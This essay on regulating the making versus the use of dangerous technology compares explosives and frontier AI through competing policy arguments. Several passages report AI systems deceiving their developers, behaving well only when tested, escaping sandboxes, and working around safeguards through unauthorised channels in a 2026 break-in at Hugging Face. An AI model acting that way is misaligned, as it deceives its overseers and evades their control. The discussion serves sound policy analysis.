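# Regulating the making of dangerous technology or only its use: explosives, other hazards and AI

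## The stages at which law can act, from making to use

Governments control dangerous things by setting rules for particular stages, such as manufacture, sale, storage or use. Which stage to regulate is an old question in safety law, and writers on advanced AI regulation have been divided over it since about 2023. Under a law that covered only use, a man who built a bomb in his garage and promised never to set it off would commit no offence until he broke the promise. Few legal systems rely on such a promise, though they differ in what they forbid.

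The dispute is whether the same answer should apply to a company that wants to build a very powerful AI model and promises that nobody will use it to do harm. Industrial explosive is a fairer comparison than a bomb, which has only one purpose. Quarries and mines depend on industrial explosive, but a thief can use the same batch to hurt people. The most capable AI models are likewise *general-purpose* (or *dual-use*), meaning that people can use them for many purposes, harmful and harmless.

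### Six stages

A legislature could step in at any of six stages in the life of a dangerous technology. First, somebody obtains the inputs, which may include *precursors*, ingredients that are not themselves the hazard but are needed to make it. The second stage is *creation*, when somebody makes the technology. Somebody then possesses it, perhaps for years without using it. *Distribution* passes the technology, or access to it, to other people. *Use*, or operation, means putting it to work, whether the user is its maker or someone else. The last stage is harm, which follows in some cases. *Upstream* means nearer to the making, and *downstream* means nearer to the final use.

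| Stage | A batch of industrial explosive | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining inputs | A manufacturer buys ammonium nitrate and fuel | A developer buys or rents specialised chips and gathers data |
| Making | The plant mixes and packs the batch | A training run turns the data into weights |
| Possessing | The batch sits in a guarded store | The weights sit on the developer's servers |
| Distributing | The manufacturer sells cases to a quarry | The developer opens a service to customers, or publishes the weights |
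| Using | A blaster fires a charge in the rock | A customer, or the developer's own staff, runs the model on a task |
| Causing harm | Flying rock injures a passer-by, or a thief bombs a building | A fraudster deceives people with the output, or the running system breaks into somebody's computers |

A *training run* is the computation that produces a model from data. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) describes the steps for a language model. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds in part of a sentence, compares the model's output with the word that actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to that word. After a great many repetitions, the resulting numbers are the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short piece of code (under 300 lines for Meta's Llama 3) can run the model.

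A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. To single out such models before anyone knows what they can do, legislators have often used a *compute threshold*, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train the model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

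Once a model exists, its developer can use it inside the company, for example to write software or to help with research on the next model. This *internal deployment* means that an AI model may be in heavy use before it is distributed, or without ever being distributed. Use can even overlap with making. Howard points out that a developer may connect a model to outside systems during training, for instance to evaluate it. He classes that as deployment and grants that it could cause harm.

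*Release* is the most ambiguous of these words. Howard uses it only for giving the weights and code to someone else. Companies and journalists also use it for opening a service, where customers send in requests and the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can shut down a service but cannot recall weights that others have copied. A model has *open weights* when the developer publishes them for anyone to download. People who download them can also continue the training, which practitioners call *fine-tuning*. In Howard's example, developers fine-tuned the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B for about 0.03 percent of the time its original training had taken. This changed the model's answer on Taiwan's status from an inseparable part of China to a sovereign state. So a kind of making can start again after distribution, done by people the original developer does not know.

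*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, also sorts the field by who does what. It lists seven groups of actors, from chip manufacturers and cloud providers through model developers to end users, and notes that a single company may belong to several. Google, for example, supplies cloud computing, data, models and finished applications. A rule for "developers" may therefore apply to a company as maker, distributor or user, so the drafter has to specify which.

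The primer's rule of thumb is that upstream measures are blunter. A limit on the sale of advanced chips constrains medical research as much as weapons work, because both use the same chips. A rule about one use can leave the others alone, but it requires monitoring what users do, which is hard at scale. How blunt an upstream rule must be depends on the technology. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observes that nuclear law can conveniently separate civil from military activity, because a civil power plant can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The article finds no such line for AI.

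### What the law can do at each stage

A legislature must choose an instrument as well as a stage, and the instruments available at any stage differ greatly in severity. A *ban* forbids the activity outright. *Licensing* forbids it unless an authority has given permission in advance. A *duty of care* allows the activity but requires people to take reasonable precautions, and a *reporting duty* may require them only to tell an authority what they are doing. A *criminal offence* attaches punishment, and the statute must specify whether guilt requires intention or whether recklessness, roughly the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough. *Liability after harm* makes the responsible party pay the victims, and under *strict liability* it must pay whether or not it was careless.

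The Institute for Law & AI groups such instruments by timing. Licences and compulsory tests before deployment are meant to prevent harm, while incident reports and orders to take content down respond to it. Liability responds to harm but also helps prevent it, because the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful. Prevention is most valuable when the harm cannot be undone, but it requires someone to predict the harm correctly. A legislature that waits for events can fit its rules to what happened, but those rules come too late to protect the first victims.

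"Regulating creation" can therefore mean anything from requiring a report to imposing a ban backed by prison sentences. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, included one of the lighter measures, which required anyone acquiring a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, went further. In its final form, it would have required developers to submit safety plans for models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Some researchers would have the government license each training run above a compute threshold. At the strict end, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, US Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar's summary of their 2026 bill,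 combines a ban on "superintelligent" systems with a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has its rules in place. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which analyses how such measures might fare in American courts, also considers limits on AI research, which would apply at an earlier stage than training. Because these measures differ so much, an argument against licensing training runs is not by itself an argument against reporting requirements.

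Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating the uses of AI can be as onerous as regulating models, and often more so. They cite the European Union's AI Act and the American state bills that followed it. The burden falls first on businesses that use AI, but developers lose customers if the cost of compliance deters those businesses.

A single bill can also cover most of the stages at once, including creation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article hostile to the Sanders–Casar bill, reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six listed traits, and that "deploy" includes use inside the company. The bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

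### Three reasons for acting at the making stage

People may have any of three reasons for wanting the law to act when a thing is made. Each reason calls for a different rule, and an objection that defeats one reason may not defeat the others.

**The making is itself dangerous.** An explosives plant can blow up while workers are mixing a batch, even if nobody ever uses the product. Rules to reduce this danger govern how far the plant stands from houses, how much material one room may hold, and who may work there. The counterpart for AI would be harm during the training run. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, denies that such harm is possible. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that can do no harm until somebody uses it, so developing one "cannot be a harmful activity". He later discusses models connected to outside systems during training, but this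 is consistent with his claim because he counts the connection as use. A reader who counts it as part of the making will reach a different conclusion.

**Somebody may misuse or steal the finished thing.** The man may later break his promise about his bomb, and the promise does not bind a burglar. Secure storage and checks on buyers partly address this risk, and both operate after the making. Anyone who cites the risk to justify control over creation must therefore also show that these later controls would fail or come too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes such a case for AI. It argues that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unpredictably and go undetected, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely deployed model, and that models can spread rapidly, which lets people get round the safeguards. Howard's reply, separate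 from his point about mathematical functions, is that nobody can make a general-purpose device incapable of misuse, so rules that demand safe models will end up confining full access to a handful of companies. He regards that concentration of power as the greater danger.

**The finished technology may act on its own.** Explosives offer almost no precedent for this. A decaying stick of dynamite can go off when nobody intends it, but it has no goal. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that frontier AI systems may soon operate with unprecedented autonomy and show a propensity to deceive their users and developers, including during training. They add that the experimental evidence for deception is preliminary and that researchers dispute how well it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. A promise about how such a system will be used would give little assurance, since the system could cause harm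 without a person deciding that it should. But a model can't act until somebody runs it, so this is a reason to control training only so far as training already involves running the model in conditions where it could affect something, or so far as nobody could be trusted to leave the finished model switched off.

Advocates seldom separate the risk that people will misuse a system from the risk posed by the system's own conduct. The dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues list include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, which is misuse, and evading human control, which is the system's own conduct. The Sanders and Casar summary defines superintelligence in two ways, as performance at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks and as the capacity to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the first definition and be worrying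 mainly because of who might get hold of it.

The three reasons often come with a practical consideration, which is that the early stages may be easier to police. An essay in Persuasion supporting a moratorium on superintelligence argues that monitoring is possible because building such a system takes a very large industrial process. It warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Ease of policing affects whether a rule about making would work, but the rule would still need a danger to justify it.

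### How the dispute took its present form

The two sides of the AI debate set out their positions in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting by their developers, and means of enforcement that might include licences for deployment and possibly for development. Howard replied that July under the heading "Regulate usage, not development". Early official efforts, such as the EU's AI Act and the testing programme of Britain's AI Safety Institute, concentrated on the period before deployment, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The argument then moved to California's legislature with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The best-known version of Howard's slogan appeared the following January in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which Perault (2025) wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital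 firm that invests in technology start-ups. Perault writes that if someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators do not draw up a separate regime for making hammers. Texas legislators were by then considering HB 1709, a bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan treat as the model of a use-based law; their own proposal, in July 2025, was to regulate the large developers as companies. In September 2026 legislators in two countries went furthest in the other direction, proposing to ban superintelligence outright. Sanders announced his bill on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. Five days later the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We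 must ban it*, by the campaigner Miotti. By November Casar was calling for a narrower law against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement, so that using one model is also making the next.

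## The case for regulating only use

Perault argues that governments have long regulated what people do with a technology and left its manufacture alone. He writes that no single law governs the building of computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is held responsible for it. His main example is the internet, which Congress helped to spread in the early 1990s without imposing legal requirements on the protocols that computers use to exchange data (TCP/IP), load websites (HTTP) and send email (SMTP). The law applied instead to the browsers and websites that people used directly.

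Andreessen Horowitz, which published his post, has money at stake, because rules on development would raise costs for the AI developers it invests in. Others have reached the same view from different positions. Howard, by his own account, co-wrote the paper behind the training method that today's language models use, and he wants developers to keep publishing weights. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, a submission to a US Senate forum, called for regulating AI's applications and opposed regulating the technology itself. Ng co-founded the online-teaching company Coursera and runs an investment firm, AI Fund.

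Between them these writers rely on five premises:

1. Harm comes from acts, and a model does nothing until somebody runs it.
2. Existing law already forbids most of the harmful acts.
3. A general-purpose tool has no fixed level of danger.
4. Duties on making fall hardest on small developers and on open research.
5. A legislature cannot foresee which models will turn out to be harmful.

People who accept all five may still want different laws, because "regulating use" has two meanings. Dean Ball, later Ramakrishnan's co-author, distinguished them in May 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A legislature can write separate rules for each application of AI, such as its use in classrooms, police departments or insurance, or it can rely on laws about conduct that apply whatever the tool, such as laws against fraud. Ball favours laws about conduct. His example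 of the other approach is the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. On the day he wrote, OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. A teacher may lawfully read a pupil's face, and Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT to do the same. Perault's position is close to Ball's, while Ng and Howard would add special rules for the more dangerous applications.

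### Harm comes from acts

Howard claims that a model is harmless until somebody uses it. To illustrate this, he prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. He says harm becomes possible when somebody connects the model's output to a person, a computer or a machine. He therefore wants the law to cover *deployment*, meaning the creation and running of a system that uses the weights. He would include systems that run only inside the developer's company, because he sees no safety reason to treat them differently from public ones.

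This makes his position stricter than the slogan "regulate usage" suggests. He also counts connecting a half-trained model to outside systems as deployment, so he sees no need for separate rules on training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the properties people fear most, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and that users could seldom detect them. If an AI system might blackmail or defraud the person using it, a rule addressed to that person makes little sense. Howard can answer that the duties he proposes would fall on whoever runs the system. For ChatGPT that is OpenAI, which can test the system and decline to run it. This answer works while a company keeps its model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can then run the system. Howard would leave publication unregulated because he thinks harm can follow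 only when somebody deploys the model. One could make the same argument about selling dynamite to a stranger, since the sale itself injures nobody.

### Existing law already forbids the acts

Perault lists the laws he thinks prosecutors and regulators can already use, including those on fraud, civil rights, antitrust, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. None of them makes an exception for AI. An article in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, as an example. Congress passed it before algorithms were common in medicine, but it governs what medical AI may do with patients' data because it protects the data regardless of the tool used.

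The most telling support came in September 2026 from Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Few people had better reason to complain about the existing law, since OpenAI's models had broken into his company's systems that July. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), which itself opposes new regulation, reports that he told a Politico event that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and that the task is mainly to enforce it and adapt it to AI. He had also called for meaningful penalties. He too has an interest, because his business depends on people sharing models freely.

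The same attack shows that a prosecutor may have a forbidden act and nobody to convict. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by a legal scholar, reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around their developers' safeguards. Computer-crime statutes typically punish a person who breaks in deliberately, which would exclude the company's employees if none of them intended the break-in. A civil claim against the company would be easier, since a victim can often win by proving carelessness. Ball's approach also allows legislators to amend the law where AI makes new crimes possible. But these answers give up part of the premise, because they concede that the present statutes leave gaps.

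In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize the reliance on old law more generally. They borrow the programmers' term "technical debt", the extra work that accumulates when software is built on hasty patches, and argue that governments run up a similar debt when they apply laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. Their complaint counts against the claim that existing law is enough, but a new agency could still regulate AI by use.

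### A general-purpose tool has no fixed danger

Ng compares AI to an electric motor. The same motor, he wrote in TIME in 2024, can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The manufacturer cannot guarantee that no buyer will build the bomb, so a law that made it liable would put it in an impossible position. But a regulator can examine a blender or a car, because each has a known purpose and its risks follow from that purpose.

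In his Senate statement, Ng uses the motor comparison to argue against compute thresholds. He grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but argues that horsepower is a poor guide to risk because either could drive a dangerous medical device or power machinery in a laboratory that makes a bioweapon. He says the same of model size, since a small model can also give bad medical advice or generate disinformation.

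The comparison is sound for harms of that kind, which need little capability, but it is weaker for harms that depend on skill. A motor provides torque but doesn't teach anyone how to build a bomb, whereas a capable model may supply knowledge that its user lacks. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some extreme risks come irreducibly from the model, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

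In his Senate statement, Ng replied that advice is a small part of such a crime. ChatGPT can tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one remains very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted thought the same was true of making a bioweapon. He was writing about much weaker models, soon after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In the summer of 2026, Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an article wary of heavy restriction, described Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as models that were extraordinarily good at hacking and could become capable advisers to bioterrorists.

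Ng estimated the risk that an AI system destroys humanity by its own conduct. He put the chance that a leading system "goes rogue" at 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on how the steps are related. A system able to acquire such means would probably also be good at escaping notice, and if several companies train their models in similar ways, a fault in one may be present in the others. The second and third chances could then be far higher than 1 in 100 once a system has gone rogue. The calculation matters because a law that waits for harmful acts is much easier to defend if no single act can be catastrophic.

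### Cost, concentration and capture

Perault argues that rules on development will leave consumers with fewer companies to choose from, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules and a start-up cannot. Howard similarly argues, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them.

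A law requiring developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it would create a problem for open research that money would not solve. Howard concludes that no developer could honestly give that assurance, because fine-tuning can change a published model cheaply. The strongest models would then be available only as services from companies that keep the weights private.

Howard thinks this outcome is itself dangerous. People inside those companies could use the full model for anything, while everyone else would have only limited access. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, the insiders would gain an enormous advantage, and outsiders would have a strong incentive to steal the weights or to spend the $100 million or so that he thought training a rival would cost in 2023. A licensing board with the final say over who may build the technology might become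 the most powerful body in the world. Unlike Ng's argument, Howard's therefore gets stronger as AI becomes more dangerous. The Mint article shares part of this worry, warning that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would acquire great power and the eventual release would be a sudden shock.

The claims about the cost of compliance go further than the evidence, and neither Perault nor Ng gives a figure. Ng predicted that companies would need "armies of lawyers" to comply with SB 1047, but he acknowledged that amendments had exempted developers from some requirements below thresholds of $10 million or $100 million, depending on the work. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, which few start-ups could pay. In Fortune (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer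 of modern AI who supported the bill, called its requirements light and a bare minimum.

These replies address only the direct burden on small companies. A start-up that builds its products on another developer's open model would still suffer if the large developers stopped publishing their weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that a threshold that exempts small developers may miss an influential and potentially risky model, since a small company can build one, as China's DeepSeek did.

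*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Ng told the Senate forum that some large companies promote fear of AI so that licensing or reporting rules will "pull up the ladder" behind them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives general reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Legislators who know they lack expertise then seek advice from the companies they mean to regulate.

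Malone News, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, compares it to federal meat inspection. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they persuaded legislators to have the Treasury keep paying for inspectors. Smaller competitors then had to meet the same requirements with fewer resources. An industry's leaders can therefore profit from safety law, though the law may still have made meat safer.

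AI money has backed opposing sides in the 2026 American elections, so this spending does not settle which rules the industry's leaders would profit from. Malone News reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee. In one congressional race in Manhattan, a group funded by AI billionaires spent more than $1 million against a co-sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and Anthropic's political arm spent $450,000 defending him. Rules on use can be captured too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because it might be captured, observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage without seeking new barriers. It adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose livelihoods AI threatens also have reason to capture a regulator.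 Those groups would have at least as much influence over rules on using AI in their own professions as over rules on making it.

Rules on use can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's HB 1709, which would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, health care or jobs. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to use a language model to help draft the job description. The bill exempted firms that the federal government classes as small businesses, but Ball and Ramakrishnan still expected it to deter some companies from adopting AI and to push decisions about adoption up to senior management,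 even though new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best through scattered experiments.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes similar problems with imposing duties on companies that modify other people's models. High costs may drive these companies out of the market or lead them to ignore the rules, and they may lack the access they need to find and fix risks. Sam Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in Ball's Hyperdimensional post, had concluded that regulating technology by use often produces a far broader law than regulating the technology itself. Ball replied that Hammond had confused rules on applications with rules on conduct. A commenter under the post, evidently Hammond himself, accepted the distinction and said that Ball's example proves the point about applications. The claim that regulating use costs little therefore depends largely on limiting it to general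 rules of conduct, which also do the least to prevent harm in advance.

### A legislature cannot foresee which models will be harmful

Governor Newsom relied on this premise when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, which Strange Loop Canon reproduces, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Howard argues that a model need not be large or complex to be dangerous, and his examples include Robodebt. This Australian government scheme used a simple automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe, and Howard links it to suicides.

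Testing before release cannot remove the uncertainty, according to an article in Fortune (2026), because a regulator would have to anticipate every setting the system might work in and every tool it might use, including some that do not yet exist. The article proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modeled on the rules for driving or medical practice.

The difficulty of predicting the future is an argument against rules on applications too. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators would have to identify the main risks of each use in advance, and that general-purpose systems may make possible kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity that do not yet exist. Harris told the Canadian committee that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. A law on conduct largely avoids this problem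 because Parliament or Congress can forbid fraud without predicting how anyone will commit it, and a court can apply the prohibition to a method nobody had thought of.

The drawback is that a law on conduct prevents harm mainly by threatening people with punishment or damages. The threat works on a bank or a hospital, which has assets to lose and is easy for officials to find. It does little to stop someone who expects to escape detection or is willing to die, and courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe from someone with no money.

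### What a use-based regime would need

Regulating only use therefore requires more government involvement than its slogans suggest. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training to bring cases over the misuse of AI, and that federal and state agencies may need money to coordinate and share information. Ng would fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study specific risks, and would require the largest platforms to disclose information to government agencies, academics and journalists. He wants this because a company may not know what harm it is doing. For years, he writes, YouTube's staff were not broadly aware that a recommendation system tuned to hold viewers' attention was amplifying hateful material.

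Rules also have to become stricter as the application becomes more dangerous. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, urged the EU to concentrate on how companies deploy models in high-risk settings. Howard names health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as such settings. He would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and, in some cases, to undergo safety checks and audits first. Ng would also consider the number of users. He argues that a chatbot with 100 million users needs more scrutiny than a research project with 100, and that its owner can better afford the paperwork. These duties would apply before any harm occurred, so this kind of regulation would do much more than punish wrongdoers.

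The hardest requirement to meet is that officials can trace the user. A company that runs its model as a service can keep records of its customers and cut off those who break the rules. Somebody who downloads open weights and runs them at home leaves no such record. Another article in Tech Policy Press points out that hostile states and professional scammers already operate outside the law and that licence terms will not deter them. Howard concedes that regulating open software can only define what is legal, not control what people do. Closer monitoring might identify more offenders, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, predicts that a government determined to police everyone's use of AI would end up surveilling everyone. Howard makes the same objection to limits on training, which he thinks officials could enforce only by watching personal computers. Supporters of use-based law who also want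 open weights must accept that some users will stay anonymous.

Howard proposes guarding the things an anonymous user would need to do serious damage. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he considers a far smaller and less intrusive job than restricting the world's computers. This would regulate the use of AI but the making of the pathogen, since it would stop the user before the pathogen existed.

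## The case for regulating creation

People who want controls on the creation of AI would treat models as Howard treats pathogens, and act before they exist. They argue that some artefacts can do irreversible harm on a large scale. Once such an artefact exists, somebody may steal, leak or misuse it, or it may act on its own, and the threat of punishment will not stop everyone who might use it. Its makers, however, are few and easy to find, and they have the knowledge and means to reduce the danger, so the law should regulate them early.

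The argument needs the claims about harm to explain why prevention matters and the claims about makers to explain why it might work. If millions of people could train a dangerous model at home, a rule about training would be as hard to enforce as a rule about use.

### From irreversible harm to the maker

Anderljung and colleagues confine their proposals to models that could cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale. Awarding damages afterwards could not undo harm of that size. In July 2023 they acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear able to cause it, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

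Delay can do irreversible harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many preventable deaths, but he still wants to slow AI development.

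Whether that is sensible depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, according to MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. That is at least a million times Ng's figure for a whole century. MacCarthy and Beier call the publicity about extinction a distraction and base their case for regulating development on the cyberattacks that AI companies' experiments caused in 2026.

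A model can also be dangerous even if it is never released. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a company might build a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately for safety research, and then decide not to release it. A thief could still copy the model from the company's servers, or an employee could leak it by mistake. The article's example of a leak is Meta's LLaMA, which became public without Meta intending it.

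Guarding a model's weights, as the owner of an explosives store guards the stock, is one alternative to restricting training, but it does little about a model that acts on its own. MacCarthy and Beier argue that a sufficiently powerful model might break out of the best *sandbox*, or isolated test environment, that anyone can now build. Preventing theft also takes work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, though the figure does not show how many were serious, and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal.

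Rules on use also depend on users obeying them. The campaign group PauseAI notes in *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* that a law aimed at users relies on potentially millions of people, while a law aimed at developers relies on far fewer. The objection is that criminal law always works this way. Thefts and murders continue, and nobody concludes that the state must control everything a criminal might use. This objection is a good one as long as each offender can do only limited damage.

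However, the offender may be an AI rather than a person. In the comments on a post by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, one reader argued that liability should always fall on the user, and another replied that "AI can be its own user". The threat of prison or damages doesn't deter software, but it can deter the company that runs it, so the reply supports duties on operators at least as much as duties on makers.

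Makers of frontier AI models are easier to find than users because training the models is expensive. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for official approval of frontier models, projected that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

A national law, though, applies only to makers within its territory. According to Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a strict rule stopped an American company from making a model, a Chinese company might therefore still make it within a year.

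Companies in the same country face a similar problem with each other. MacCarthy and Beier describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company presses ahead because it might permanently lose the race if it slowed down alone. In 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. One reason to prefer law to voluntary promises is that a law binding every domestic company removes this worry about domestic rivals, though not about foreign ones.

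As for knowledge and means, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. Whether a criminal can use a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of the system depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well the developer can see what is happening inside it. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them.

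Hatheway treats these figures as a warning, because a regulator without its own experts cannot check what companies tell it. The companies themselves may not know how to make their systems safe. MacCarthy and Beier call alignment an unsolved technical problem, even for simple AI programs. A law that requires makers to remove a danger nobody knows how to remove amounts to a ban on making the technology.

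### Why the duties would start before release

Anderljung and colleagues made the first full case for regulating the creation of frontier AI, based on three problems. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly (the *unexpected capabilities problem*), so somebody has to look for them during development, and the law has to cover models that merely could have them. Safeguards on a model in service are unreliable (the *deployment safety problem*), which is a reason to test the model before deciding whether to release it. Models can also spread quickly (the *proliferation problem*), so a developer's precautions are most useful while it still has the only copy.

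The resulting duties would apply throughout a model's life. At a minimum, a developer would assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it, and would let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the model could be released and with what restrictions, if any. The developer would monitor the model after release and reassess it if important new information emerged. The paper adds stricter standards for frontier models, whose developers would also assess the risks before training, use the best available alignment methods, and avoid large jumps in capability between generations.

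Most of the minimum duties concern the decision to release a model. Only the stricter standards would restrain training itself, and the paper describes those practices as still at an early stage. It also leaves narrow models to other laws. One of its examples is a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for the most toxic molecules it could find. The proposed rules would not cover that system because it was not a general-purpose model. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, and such standards would bind those companies.

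The CFG article argues that checks before release are necessary but not enough. Users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200, and connecting a model to extra tools can give it abilities it lacked when its developer tested it. A more advanced model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. If future systems keep learning after release, they will gradually become different from the versions testers examined. The article concludes that governments should define which systems are too risky to develop and require safety guarantees before development starts.

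These failures show that a finished model can pass its tests and still be dangerous, but not that regulators could judge it more accurately before it is built, when there is less evidence. The conclusion therefore follows only if a legislature can recognise a dangerous kind of system from what its developer is trying to build.

### Four strengths of control

People who agree that the law should act before release disagree widely about what it should do. The mildest demand is that developers assess the risks before they start training. Anderljung and colleagues include this among their stricter standards, and MacCarthy and Beier's call for scientifically based research protocols under public oversight is close to it. A duty to assess requires the developer to consider the danger in advance and leaves a record that a regulator or court can examine later, but it does not by itself stop anyone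 from training a model.

Requiring permission to train an AI model makes training unlawful by default, until an authority approves it. *Certified Safe* describes such a scheme in detail, adapted mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded a high threshold.

Before training, the company would apply for a Training Authorization. In the application, it would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would develop, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator would monitor the training. During this time, the company and the regulator would draw up a Certification Basis, a list of the requirements the model must meet before anyone may lawfully deploy it, and the company would plan experiments to show that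 the model meets each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would receive a deployment card setting out the conditions of lawful deployment and the precautions the company must keep up afterwards.

The proposal opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This history supports a check before sale, because the elixir harmed patients only after the company sold it.

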